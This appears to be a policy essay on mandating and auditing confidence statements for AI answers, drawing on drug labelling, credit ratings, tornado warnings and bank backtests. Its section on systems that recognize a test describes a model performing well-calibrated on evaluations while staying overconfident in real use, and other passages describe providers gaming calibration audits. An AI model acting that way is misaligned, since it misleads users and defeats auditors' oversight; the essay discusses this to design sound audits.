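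They tested it in two randomized trials, published in 2009, with about 450 adults in all. The control group got the small print from real advertisements. In one trial, people compared two drugs for heartburn, one of which worked much better:

| | Drug facts box | Small print |
|---|---|---|
| Knew which drug was much more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the side effects were similar | 80% | 38% |
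| Would choose the better drug if both were free | 68% | 31% |

The other trial was about drugs to prevent heart disease. Of the people given the box, 72% correctly stated how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9% of those given the small print. About two-thirds of the control group overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

These effects are large, but the choices were hypothetical and the small print was easy to improve on. Yang and colleagues describe a later experiment with 1,397 adults that compared two other one-page designs with a four-page official guide. People understood the short versions better, but were no better at applying the information to a decision.

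The FDA's advisers on risk communication unanimously recommended the box in 2009. The next year Congress told the health department to determine whether putting such a standard summary in advertising and labels would improve decisions. The department replied in 2011 that it needed at least three more years of research, and no requirement followed. The law didn't say what would happen if the department never reached a finding. Another difficulty is that somebody must choose which trial and which outcomes go into the box, and readers may compare two boxes whose trials enrolled quite different patients. The FDA has since proposed a one-page sheet for patients, which was still a proposal in 2026.

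Patients have a poor understanding of the long documents it would replace, which did not go through such testing. Yang and colleagues cite an audit of 185 Medication Guides, the leaflets that the FDA requires for certain drugs, which found that they averaged 1,923 words. When researchers questioned 449 patients about the guides, the average score was 53%, and people with low literacy scored about 24 points lower. Yet in a national survey, 87% of people who remembered getting a guide rated its difficulty between "about average" and "very easy". Asking AI users whether they understand a confidence statement would probably be just as misleading.

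### Does mandated disclosure work at all?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that legislators should give up the habit of requiring disclosure. They think it requires too much of everyone involved. Legislators must identify the information people need, companies must present it clearly, and readers must find it, understand it and use it in an unfamiliar decision. Many readers would rather not make such decisions. Each new notice also leaves readers with less attention for the others, which legislators rarely consider because they assess notices one at a time. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that simplifying the notices doesn't solve the problem, because the underlying choices are complicated. They think disclosure survives largely because it costs governments little and offends few people.

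The drug evidence supports much of this. Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of rules on patient information and found that better design usually helped people find and understand it. None of the studies directly showed fewer medication errors, injuries or deaths, partly because hardly any had examined those outcomes. The review therefore can't establish that the rules failed.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They compared policies ranging from financial reporting to terrorism alerts, and concluded that disclosure works when it becomes part of people's existing routines. Users must want the information and receive it when and where they make decisions. Their choices must then affect the company enough to make it improve. The American colour-coded terrorism alerts failed because they alarmed people without telling them what to do.

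One of their successes is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post at the door since 1998. A diner can read the letter in a second and choose to eat elsewhere. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But in 2019 Ho and colleagues re-examined the admissions and attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the numbers before grading began. The grades probably changed what restaurants and diners did, but it is doubtful that they made anyone healthier.

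A confidence figure beside an AI answer meets these conditions better than a leaflet does, so people are more likely to use it. It appears at the moment of decision, is short, and suggests an action, which is to check the answer. The unused information cards in American hospital software met none of these conditions for a doctor on a ward. People could still learn to skip a confidence figure, as they do other notices, especially if every answer carries a similar number.

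### What users make of an AI system's confidence

Without a confidence statement, people are poor judges of which AI answers to believe. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the models' ordinary explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence, which participants never saw, was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

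Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting mistakes. Opening phrases also strongly affected trust, which was highest for "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure" and lowest for "I am not sure". The researchers simulated an honest assistant by keeping only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, users' ratings were better calibrated and more clearly separated right answers from wrong ones.

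But participants' own answers did not improve. The questions were hard, and few participants knew the subject. In the experiments where people gave their own answer, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Doubt is useful only to people who have a better source to turn to, so a law that requires confidence statements should consider what the user can do next, such as open the source or pass the question to a colleague.

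It also matters whether a hedge is in the first person. In a 2024 experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that when an AI system said "I'm not sure, but...", users were less likely to accept its answers and their own final answers were more often correct. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. A provider could therefore use the impersonal wording to satisfy a vaguely worded requirement without losing users' trust.

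More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and the same AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or coloured highlighting on uncertain words.

| What users saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Final accuracy |
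|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 31 points | 66% |
| Score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 points | 62% |
| Scores for each step | 82% | 52% | 30 points | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 31 points | 65% |

None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often overall, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. Scores for each step discouraged people from checking elsewhere. People who saw these scores clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw nothing. Perhaps the detailed display made it look as if somebody had already checked.

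The scores in this experiment came directly from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select for quality. Users cannot gain much from a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The volunteers in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, by contrast, made better decisions when they received a probability of freezing. They had a meaningful figure, one simple choice to make and many nights on which to make it. Their situation was closer to that of a claims handler who sees hundreds of AI outputs a week than to that of someone asking a chatbot about a rash.

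### Professionals with AI advice

Incorrect AI advice can mislead experts too. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, found that clinicians did worse after incorrect advice in nine of the ten studies that tested it. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 study, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, and their confidence didn't follow the system's accuracy.

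*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested citations, which some people prefer to percentages. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the doctors corrected 110 of their own and changed 23 from right to wrong.

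Citations were informative on average. The AI was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors rating the citations thought a source supported the answer, and on 66% of the others. But citations also made errors more persuasive. When a doctor had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if the sources seemed not to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they seemed to. These numbers are small, and the convincing citations weren't assigned at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, the results are evidence against completely replacing a probability with the receipts that Sánchez proposed. A real passage can appear to support a false conclusion, and a low confidence figure could warn the reader when it does.

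Trials of doctors with language models have also found that the pair often does no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes several, including a 2026 randomized trial in which AI help improved diagnoses compared with ordinary reference material, but doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone. A doctor who overrules the system when it is right loses some of its benefit, so a good confidence statement should also help experts judge when to defer to it.

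People don't seem to use a general accuracy figure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, the participants were right only 49.8% of the time, so many must have rejected advice they would have done better to follow. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate.

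### Trust should follow accuracy

A statement that makes people trust AI less can look like a success, even if they become no better at telling good answers from bad. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 90% of them regardless. Compare a general warning with a confidence figure that varies from one answer to the next:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
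|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 |
| General warning | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |
| Varying confidence figure | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |

The general warning would produce the largest change in a survey about trust, but it makes the user reject 16 more right answers to avoid four wrong ones. The varying figure helps the user avoid ten wrong answers without rejecting any more right ones.

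Real warnings can have the same effect as the general warning in this example. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 500 people, information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered trust but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on the models. People who knew little about AI tended to lose the most trust and gained no confidence. The study measured how people felt about these decisions, not how well they made them, but it found no sign of the benefit that a standing disclaimer is supposed to bring.

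Regulators should judge a format for stating confidence by how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, no format widened the difference between these two rates.

### Five formats a law could fix

| Format | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Repeated decisions with a known cost of error | Some readers ignore it or can't use it |
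| Word scale | Spoken answers | Readers attach very different numbers to the same word |
| Flagged sentence | Long answers with a few doubtful claims | Text without a flag may look verified |
| Abstention | Questions where a wrong answer is worse than none | The system withholds many right answers |
| Machine-readable score | Organizations that sort outputs automatically | Its value depends on the deployer's rules |

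Numbers are the best default for text on a screen. The drug trials support using them instead of words, and an auditor can compare them with outcomes. The wording should include what the number counts, for example "about 8 in 10 answers like this one are right". This format comes from drug research, where such frequencies sometimes work better than percentages. A regulator would need to test it on AI users.

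A word scale for confidence is hard to justify unless the system speaks aloud. If a law allows one, it should define each word by a numerical range and require the number to be available on request.

How useful **flags** are depends on what triggers them. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers who used an AI coding tool. Highlighting the words the model was least likely to write did not help. Highlighting the words a programmer would probably need to change helped them work faster and make better-targeted corrections. A law that allows flags should tie them to the chance of an error that matters to the user, because users don't need to know when a model gave two synonyms similar probabilities.

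**Abstention** is easy for everyone to understand, but it can withhold many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence separates right from wrong answers about as well as is typical in published tests. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. It would answer only about 38 out of 100 questions, two of them wrongly. Newer models may separate right from wrong answers better, in which case they would withhold fewer right ones. A duty to abstain makes sense for a narrow set of dangerous questions, such as drug doses for children, but not for AI answers in general.

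**A machine-readable score** goes to the deployer's software, which can act on it even if nobody reads it. A hospital's software could hold back any dose suggestion that scores below a set threshold until a pharmacist approves it. Prescribers skipped instructions to make an extra check half the time but mostly obeyed bans, and holding back the suggestion makes the check closer to a ban. But the deployer has to pay for the extra checks and may set the threshold low to save money. People who use a chatbot at home have no deployer to protect them and still need something they can read.

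A sensible law would require every provider it covers to supply a machine-readable confidence score, and to display a number wherever a person decides alone. It should leave the exact wording to a regulator, who can change it when tests show that people misread it.

The FDA has already run a test of this kind, on a model label it wrote for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. It tested the label on 710 people and set a pass mark for each of eight main tasks, and the label met six of them. According to Yang and colleagues, 95.8% of participants recognized an overdose and 98.2% knew to give the first dose, but only 81.1% got the whole sequence right, including calling emergency services. A test for AI could set pass marks for the share of right answers that users accept and the share of wrong answers that they catch, with separate results for people who find numbers difficult.

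## Audit the numbers

A user who reads "about 9 in 10 answers like this one are right" can't tell from one answer whether the figure is accurate. Somebody has to grade many answers and compare the results with the system's stated confidence. Public bodies already run similar checks on credit ratings, drug labels, tornado warnings and banks' trading losses. Only the check on banks both compares a stated probability with outcomes and normally penalizes a mismatch.

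### Credit ratings: public records, private methods

Registered American agencies must publish their rating histories as well as their default and transition tables, so outsiders can run their own backtests. The European Union collects the same kind of data in ESMA's repository, CEREP, which publishes default rates and transition matrices (tables of how ratings moved between grades) twice a year (ESMA, 2018). Investors can use it to compare agencies, types of debt and regions. ESMA revamped it in July 2023, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA upgrades rating data repository and publishes latest data on CRA performance* (2023).

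Such records are informative but hard to judge. Of the 48,123 ratings KBRA assigned between 2011 and 2025, 775 fell to CCC+ or lower, and 153 of those reached D, its grade for default. Sixty-three of the 153 had started at investment grade. Nobody can say whether 153 defaults are too many, because KBRA's grades did not commit it to a default rate. The overall rate of 0.3% also includes ratings from 2025, which have had little time to reach D.

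The annual US examinations cover the conduct of rating agencies. The law sets eight topics, including how an agency handles complaints and where its former staff go to work. Accuracy is not on the list, and SEC staff (2025) write that they do not assess the "quality, reliability, or credibility" of ratings. They publish their findings in reports listed on the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page. The latest report is from April 2026.

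Sidley's *US SEC Office of Credit Ratings Publishes Annual Staff Report on NRSROs* (2024) counts 29 findings of non-compliance in one year's report, five of them material. It also notes that SEC staff were willing to dispute an agency's interpretation of its own methodology. But these examinations check conduct, so an agency that faithfully applied a bad method could pass every part.

European supervisors go somewhat further. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009), ESMA must verify that agencies run the required backtests and must analyse the results. CI Ratings' *Higher Ratings Show Lower Default Rates and Greater Stability* describes the accuracy ratio as a regulatory requirement. However, the ratio tests only how well ratings rank risk, so it can't show whether every grade is too generous.

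Checking ratings against a second assessment is quicker than waiting for defaults. Many American insurers hold securities with private ratings, which an agency shows only to the issuer or to chosen investors. Analysts at the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, made their own assessments of 109 securities that had switched to private ratings. The agencies' ratings averaged 2.74 notches higher, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. KBRA, which issues many private ratings, objected that the NAIC had withdrawn the report and that insurers held 8,152 privately rated securities.

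These 109 were not a random sample, which is a bigger problem than their small number. An issuer is most likely to switch to a private rating when it expects a better grade, so the gap for the other 8,000 or so could be much smaller. The sample's size matters less because a random sample of 109 would estimate the average to within about 0.6 of a notch, even if the differences had a standard deviation of three notches.

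### Drug labels: reports of harm without a denominator

Clinical trials are too small to find rare reactions. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore rely on reports that arrive after the drug goes on sale. American manufacturers must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, and doctors and patients may report any reactions they notice.

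The reports and later studies lead to many label changes. In 2017 Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a serious safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety announcement. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

Reports of drug reactions can reveal a danger that nobody expected, but the FDA can't use them to check a rate because it doesn't know what share of reactions people report. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006, and the median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported.

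Reports from a "report a mistake" button don't reliably show how often an AI system is wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a month at 90% confidence, 1,000 of them are wrong, and users report 60. If reports rise to 120 the next month, the system may have become less accurate, or users may have become more likely to report mistakes after reading a news story about AI errors. Users also can't report mistakes they don't notice. A provider should investigate the reports, but an auditor needs a random sample of all answers, including those nobody reported.

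### Tornado warnings: fewer false alarms, more missed tornadoes

Under a 1993 law on government performance, the National Weather Service has official targets for its tornado warnings, covering the share of tornadoes detected, the false alarm ratio and the lead time between warning and tornado. Three of its staff, Schoor, Gibbs and Camp (2018), write in *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that its evaluation methods have not kept up with improvements in the warnings.

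Small details in the definitions had large effects. Until October 2007 the Service counted a tornado as detected even if the warning came after it had touched down. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) points out that a service that never warned anyone in advance could have scored 100%. The Service also counted a missed tornado as having a lead time of zero, so its average lead time rose for years only because forecasters were missing fewer tornadoes. The lead time for tornadoes with an advance warning stayed at about 19 minutes from 1986 to 2011.

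Brooks and Correia counted only warnings issued before the tornado began. Forecasters warned of 26% of tornadoes in advance in 1986 and 70% in 2011. The share then dropped to 63% in 2012 and 50% in 2016. The false alarm ratio also fell.

In the spring of 2011, tornadoes killed more than 500 Americans, many of them in Joplin, Missouri, and official reviews afterwards called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters responded by demanding stronger evidence before they issued a warning. A simple model shows what that does. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 threatening storms produce a tornado. The signs of danger are stronger in those storms on average, by 1.2 standard deviations, but the two groups overlap. (Both figures are within the range that Brooks and Correia consider realistic.) The forecaster's skill is the same in both columns of this table, and only the threshold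 for issuing a warning differs:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with an advance warning | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| False alarms | 225 | 104 |
| False alarm ratio | 76% | 67% |

The higher threshold improves the false alarm ratio by nine percentage points, and 20 more tornadoes arrive without warning.

Brooks and Correia inferred the change in threshold from the pattern of warnings, because no order to raise it was on record. Their evidence is fairly good. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had drawn no similar complaints, hardly changed in 2012. Changes in tornado strength explain less than a tenth of the drop. Quieter years are an unlikely explanation, because forecasters usually have more false alarms in such years, and they had fewer. However, at about the same time the Service cut the standard warning from 45 to 30 minutes, which contributed to the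 fall in advance warnings.

The threshold had previously moved in the other direction. Glahn (2005) summarizes an earlier study in which Brooks found that a change during the 1990s had raised detection but also slightly increased false alarms.

Nobody knows whether the 2012 change did more harm than good, because no one had estimated how much harm missed tornadoes and false alarms each cause. Most of the additional missed tornadoes were weak, but Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) observe in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* that the official targets are the same whatever the tornado's strength.

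An AI regulator that set a target for false alarms alone would probably get the same response. Suppose an AI legal assistant marks doubtful answers with "check this", and a law limits how many marked answers may turn out to be right. The provider could comply by marking fewer answers, and more mistakes would reach users unmarked. An auditor should measure false alarms and unmarked mistakes together, and report serious mistakes separately from trivial ones.

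### Banks: a 99% limit and 250 days

Each day, large banks state a figure, known as value at risk, that their trading losses the next day should have only a 1% chance of exceeding. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which writes international bank rules, introduced a backtest for these figures. The supervisor counts the days on which losses exceeded the figure over 250 trading days. If a bank's figures are accurate, there should be 2.5 such days on average.

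Under the original rules, a bank's capital requirement for trading was based on its value at risk over ten days instead of one, multiplied by at least three. Four breaches or fewer carried no penalty. A fifth normally raised the multiplier to 3.4, unless the bank could show that its model was sound, and a tenth raised it to 4. Later rules changed the multipliers but kept the allowance of four breaches.

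The chance of exactly k breaches for an honest bank is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding this up for zero to four breaches gives 89.2%, so an honest bank has a 10.8% chance of reaching the penalty zone. Over ten separate years, that chance rises to 68%. The same formula gives the results for banks whose limits are wrong:

| True share of days with a breach | Chance of five or more breaches |
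|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% (as stated) | 11% |
| 2% | 56% |
| 3% | 87% |

A bank that breaches its limit twice as often as it claims still has a 44% chance of avoiding a penalty. The test does not reliably catch banks that moderately understate their risk, yet it often penalizes honest ones. These calculations assume that breaches are independent, but real ones tend to cluster in a crisis.

Under this rule, banks both overstated and understated their risk. In 2008, Pérignon, Deng and Wang studied the six largest Canadian banks, using daily figures extracted from graphs in annual reports. They found two breaches in 7,354 trading days, when accurate limits would have produced about 74. They attributed the difference to extreme caution and to models that underestimated how much diversification reduces risk. The backtest had no penalty for overstating risk, although doing so did require the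 banks to hold more capital.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found the opposite problem in a 2017 study of large banks. When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more breaches in the next quarter, which suggests that it had begun to understate its risk. This was most common when the whole financial system was under stress, which is also when supervisors most need accurate figures. AI providers may respond in the same way to a one-sided test. A provider with comfortable sales could report low confidence figures to be safe, while one about to lose a large contract could inflate them.

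### How many answers must an auditor grade?

The assistant described earlier tells lawyers whether an old judgment is still good law. An answer counts as right if at least two of three qualified lawyers reach the same conclusion without seeing it. The provider claims that 90% of the answers marked "90%" are right. An auditor wants to know whether the true figure is 85%.

The auditor has to limit two kinds of mistake. A common choice is to accept a 5% chance of failing an honest provider and to require an 80% chance of catching a dishonest or mistaken one. The second figure is the power of the test. If p₀ is the claimed accuracy and p₁ the true one, the number of answers needed is approximately

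n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The constants come from the normal distribution, which has 5% of its area above 1.645 standard deviations and 80% below 0.842. For 90% and 85%, the two terms in the square brackets are 0.494 and 0.301. Their sum is 0.794, and 0.794² / 0.05² is about 252.

| Claimed accuracy | True accuracy | Answers to grade | Errors expected if the claim is true | Errors expected if it is false |
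|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | about 250 | 25 | 38 |
| 99% | 98% | about 800 | 8 | 16 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | about 8,000 | 8 | 16 |

In the last two rows, the auditor has to distinguish about eight errors from about 16. When errors are ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many answers to collect the same number. The formula slightly underestimates the answers needed because errors come in whole numbers. With 250 answers, for instance, the auditor could fail any provider with 34 errors or more. An honest provider would then fail about 4% of the time, and a provider with 85% accuracy would fail about 76% of the time. An exact calculation for the second row gives about 900 answers instead of 800.

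The bank test checks a 99% claim with 250 observations, fewer than a third of the number needed to detect that the true figure is only 98%.

Claims of high confidence are expensive to check when people grade the answers. If each lawyer spends an hour on a question and charges $150, a panel of three costs $450. The audit would cost about $113,000 for the first row, $360,000 for the second and $3.6 million for the third. The auditor can save some of this money by calling the third lawyer only when the first two disagree, because the third can't otherwise change the result. If each lawyer has an 80% chance of endorsing the answer, the first two disagree 32% of the time, and the average panel shrinks from 3 lawyers to 2.32.

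A law could forbid providers from stating a figure higher than their evidence supports. If a system gives 300 answers without an error, its true accuracy is probably at least 99%, because a system with exactly 99% accuracy would do that only 5% of the time. Supporting a figure of 99.9% would take about 3,000 answers without an error. Checking that many is practical when a program can do it, as with whether a citation exists, but not when a panel has to judge each answer.

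Three complications push the numbers up:

- The sample sizes apply to each stated figure separately. An auditor who tests "70%", "80%" and "90%" needs enough answers at all three.
- A test that also catches confidence figures that are too low needs about 315 answers in the first row, if the total chance of failing an honest provider stays at 5%.
- Answers on the same subject tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the 250 answers come in 25 groups of ten, each about one judgment, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The sample then carries only as much information as 89 independent answers.

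### How a provider could pass without helping users

The easiest way to pass a calibration test is to state the average every time, which can hide large differences between questions. Suppose 65% of questions are easy and the assistant gets 98% of them right, while the other 35% are hard and it gets 75% right. Its overall accuracy is 0.65 × 98% + 0.35 × 75%, or about 90%, so the provider could print "90%" beside every answer and pass. A lawyer with a hard question would then face a 25% chance of error, two and a half times the 10% she would expect from the label.

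The Brier score reflects the difference. Always stating 90% scores 0.090 here, while stating 98% for easy questions and 75% for hard ones scores a better 0.078. No fixed pass mark would suit every set of questions, but the auditor can build a simple benchmark, such as a table of the assistant's past accuracy by type of question. If a provider's figures score worse than the table on new questions, the provider is either withholding useful information or doesn't have it.

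Passing takes even less knowledge than this. A provider that always states the average must at least know the average, and will fail if it changes. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing at all can become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens. The forecaster only has to see each outcome before making the next forecast, and to choose partly at random. A simplified version uses the figures 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%:

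1. For each figure, keep a tally of how many events followed it, minus how many it implied. If the forecaster has said 40% ten times and six events followed, the tally for 40% is +2.
2. If any figure has a tally of zero, state that one.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring figures where the lower has a positive tally and the higher a negative one. There must be such a pair, because the tally for 0% can't be negative and the tally for 100% can't be positive.
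4. Pick one of the two at random. The chance of picking each is proportional to the size of the other's tally.

Suppose the tally is +6 for 40% and −3 for 50%. The forecaster says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. If the event happens, it worsens the record at 40% or improves the record at 50%. If it doesn't happen, it does the reverse. With these probabilities, the effects nearly balance in either case. Over many forecasts, the average miscalibration shrinks to a small remainder, which the forecaster can make as small as desired by spacing the figures more closely. The method works even against an opponent who knows it and chooses the outcomes, as long as the opponent can't predict the random picks.

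The theorem means that a legislator cannot rely on calibration alone to test a forecaster, however long the record. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to a very broad class of tests, including any test that uses only one forecaster's record and almost never fails a real expert. Later theorists showed that tests that compare two forecasters are harder to cheat, which is another reason to score a provider against a rival or a simple table.

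An auditor can also block the method by collecting all the answers before grading any of them, because the method works only if the provider sees the outcomes as they arrive.

### Testing groups of questions separately

An auditor can expose a mixture of easy and hard questions with few answers by testing each group separately, because the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is large within each group. If the auditor grades 40 hard questions marked "90%" and fails the provider for eight or more errors, an honest provider will fail 4% of the time. A provider whose true accuracy on hard questions is 75% will fail about 82% of the time. Detecting a gap of five points takes 250 answers.

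The auditor, not the provider, should decide which questions are hard. For legal research, the auditor could sort questions by jurisdiction, the age of the judgment and how many later cases cite it. The auditor should fix these groups before grading, since anyone who searches long enough will find a group with bad results. If an auditor tests 20 independent groups and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly failing an honest provider in each, that provider has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Lowering the risk in each group to 0.25% keeps the overall risk at about 5%, but requires more answers per group.

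In 2018 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, a training goal that requires confidence figures to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, even when the groups overlap. A provider could use their method to correct an existing system if it had enough graded answers from each group.

A law also has to define equal treatment of groups, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. American courts have used this program to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and the program's developer replied that the scores were calibrated for both groups. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that an auditing tool has confirmed both claims.

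Both can be true when reoffending is more common in one group. Suppose a program gives every defendant a risk of either 20% or 80%, and both figures are accurate:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a risk of 20% | 50 | 80 |
| Defendants with a risk of 80% | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants who do not reoffend | 50 | 68 |
| Of those, rated 80% | 10 (20%) | 4 (6%) |

The figures are calibrated in each group, yet a person who will not reoffend is more than three times as likely to get a high score in group 1 as in group 2. No adjustment can remove both kinds of disparity unless the predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Calibration within each group is the natural requirement for a law on confidence statements, because users act on the stated figure, but calibration doesn't establish whether a system's decisions are fair.

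### Systems that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the scheme by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the case as a warning about relying on tests done before a product goes on sale.

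An AI model may behave differently in a test even if nobody programmed it to. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. A human comparison group did so 92% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so an auditor should assume that a current model can often recognize a test.

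Recognizing a test is harmless in itself, but a model could learn to state cautious, well-calibrated figures on questions that look like an exam while remaining overconfident elsewhere. Training could produce this without any intention to cheat, because providers train confidence on practice questions with known answers, which tend to be short, tidy and self-contained. A lawyer's real question may come with a long contract attached and a misspelled case name.

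An auditor could check whether a model performs differently on tests by comparing its accuracy on test questions and real ones at the same stated confidence. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% would take about 540 answers of each kind. Grading only real answers and comparing their accuracy with the stated 90% would take about 250, because chance affects only one sample. This second method is better unless the auditor is interested in the difference between tests and real use, since it needs fewer answers and includes no test questions for the model to recognize.

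### Sampling live answers and retesting after updates

An auditor needs a record of each answer and the confidence the user saw to grade real answers. The provider or deployer should store this when the system gives the answer, so nobody can revise the figure later. The auditor should draw the sample at random. If a deployer chose which answers to submit, the results would be as hard to interpret as the 109 privately rated securities.

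Auditing an AI system's stated confidence is harder in law than in weather forecasting, because lawyers' questions are often confidential. A law firm could have lawyers grade a random sample of the system's answers that they have not seen before, and share only the stated confidence figures and the grades. An outside auditor bound by the same duty of confidentiality could regrade some of them. For systems without such records, the auditor could send questions through ordinary customer accounts, with wording taken from closed cases.

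An auditor can use each of these hidden questions only once, because the provider's servers receive the question and the provider could later find it and train on it. The auditor therefore needs a steady supply of new ones. Questions about recent judgments are useful because no model's training data can include how later courts treated those judgments.

An auditor's access determines what the audit can find. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish outsiders who can only use the product, independent auditors with some inside information, and internal teams that can see everything. Public access is enough to test the confidence figure shown to users. Taking a random sample of users' actual questions requires access to the records, so a law that relies on live sampling has to grant auditors that access.

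A good audit result can also become outdated if the provider replaces the model, changes the hidden instructions it receives or adjusts the formula that corrects its confidence figures. In earlier experiments, rewording the request for confidence could change the figures noticeably, so even a small edit can invalidate an audit. A law could require the provider to test the old and new versions on the same fresh questions before release, and the auditor to grade a sample of the answers given to users soon afterwards.

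Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditing should be continuous for similar reasons, since users and their questions change even when the software does not. But an auditor who ran a separate test every month, with a 5% chance of failing an honest provider each time, would have a 46% chance of failing that provider at least once a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the chance on each monthly test would have to fall to about 0.4%. Detecting 85% accuracy when the provider claims 90% would then take about 475 answers a month instead of 250. The auditor could grade fewer answers by checking a small sample every month as an early warning and running the full test once a year and after each major update.

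## Attach consequences that survive in court

If an audit finds that answers given with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, little will change unless the provider loses something as a result. American courts have usually dismissed suits over wrong credit ratings, have made drug manufacturers pay for a single missing warning, and have almost never held government weather forecasters liable. Each approach affected what raters, manufacturers and forecasters were willing to say about risk.

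### Ratings as protected opinions

American rating agencies have long argued that a rating is an opinion about the future, protected as free speech by the First Amendment. If a court accepts this, an investor must prove not just carelessness but "actual malice", meaning that the agency knew the rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

*Credit Rating Agency Litigation* (Kaplan and Hupart, 2014) found that courts had dismissed most suits over structured securities, but on statutory and common-law grounds rather than free speech. (Kaplan had represented Fitch.) The free-speech defence had already weakened in 2009, when a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to ratings shared only with a select group of investors. According to ABC News' *Ruling*, the judge said investors could challenge an opinion that the agency did not genuinely hold or that had no basis in fact.

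In 2014 the California Court of Appeal allowed a similar suit by CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, which had lost money on top-rated notes. The court accepted that a forecast is normally an opinion. But these agencies had inside knowledge of the investment vehicles behind the notes and had helped design them, and their ratings also described the vehicles' current financial condition, so the court thought a jury could treat the ratings as statements of fact. It decided only that CalPERS had enough of a case to continue.

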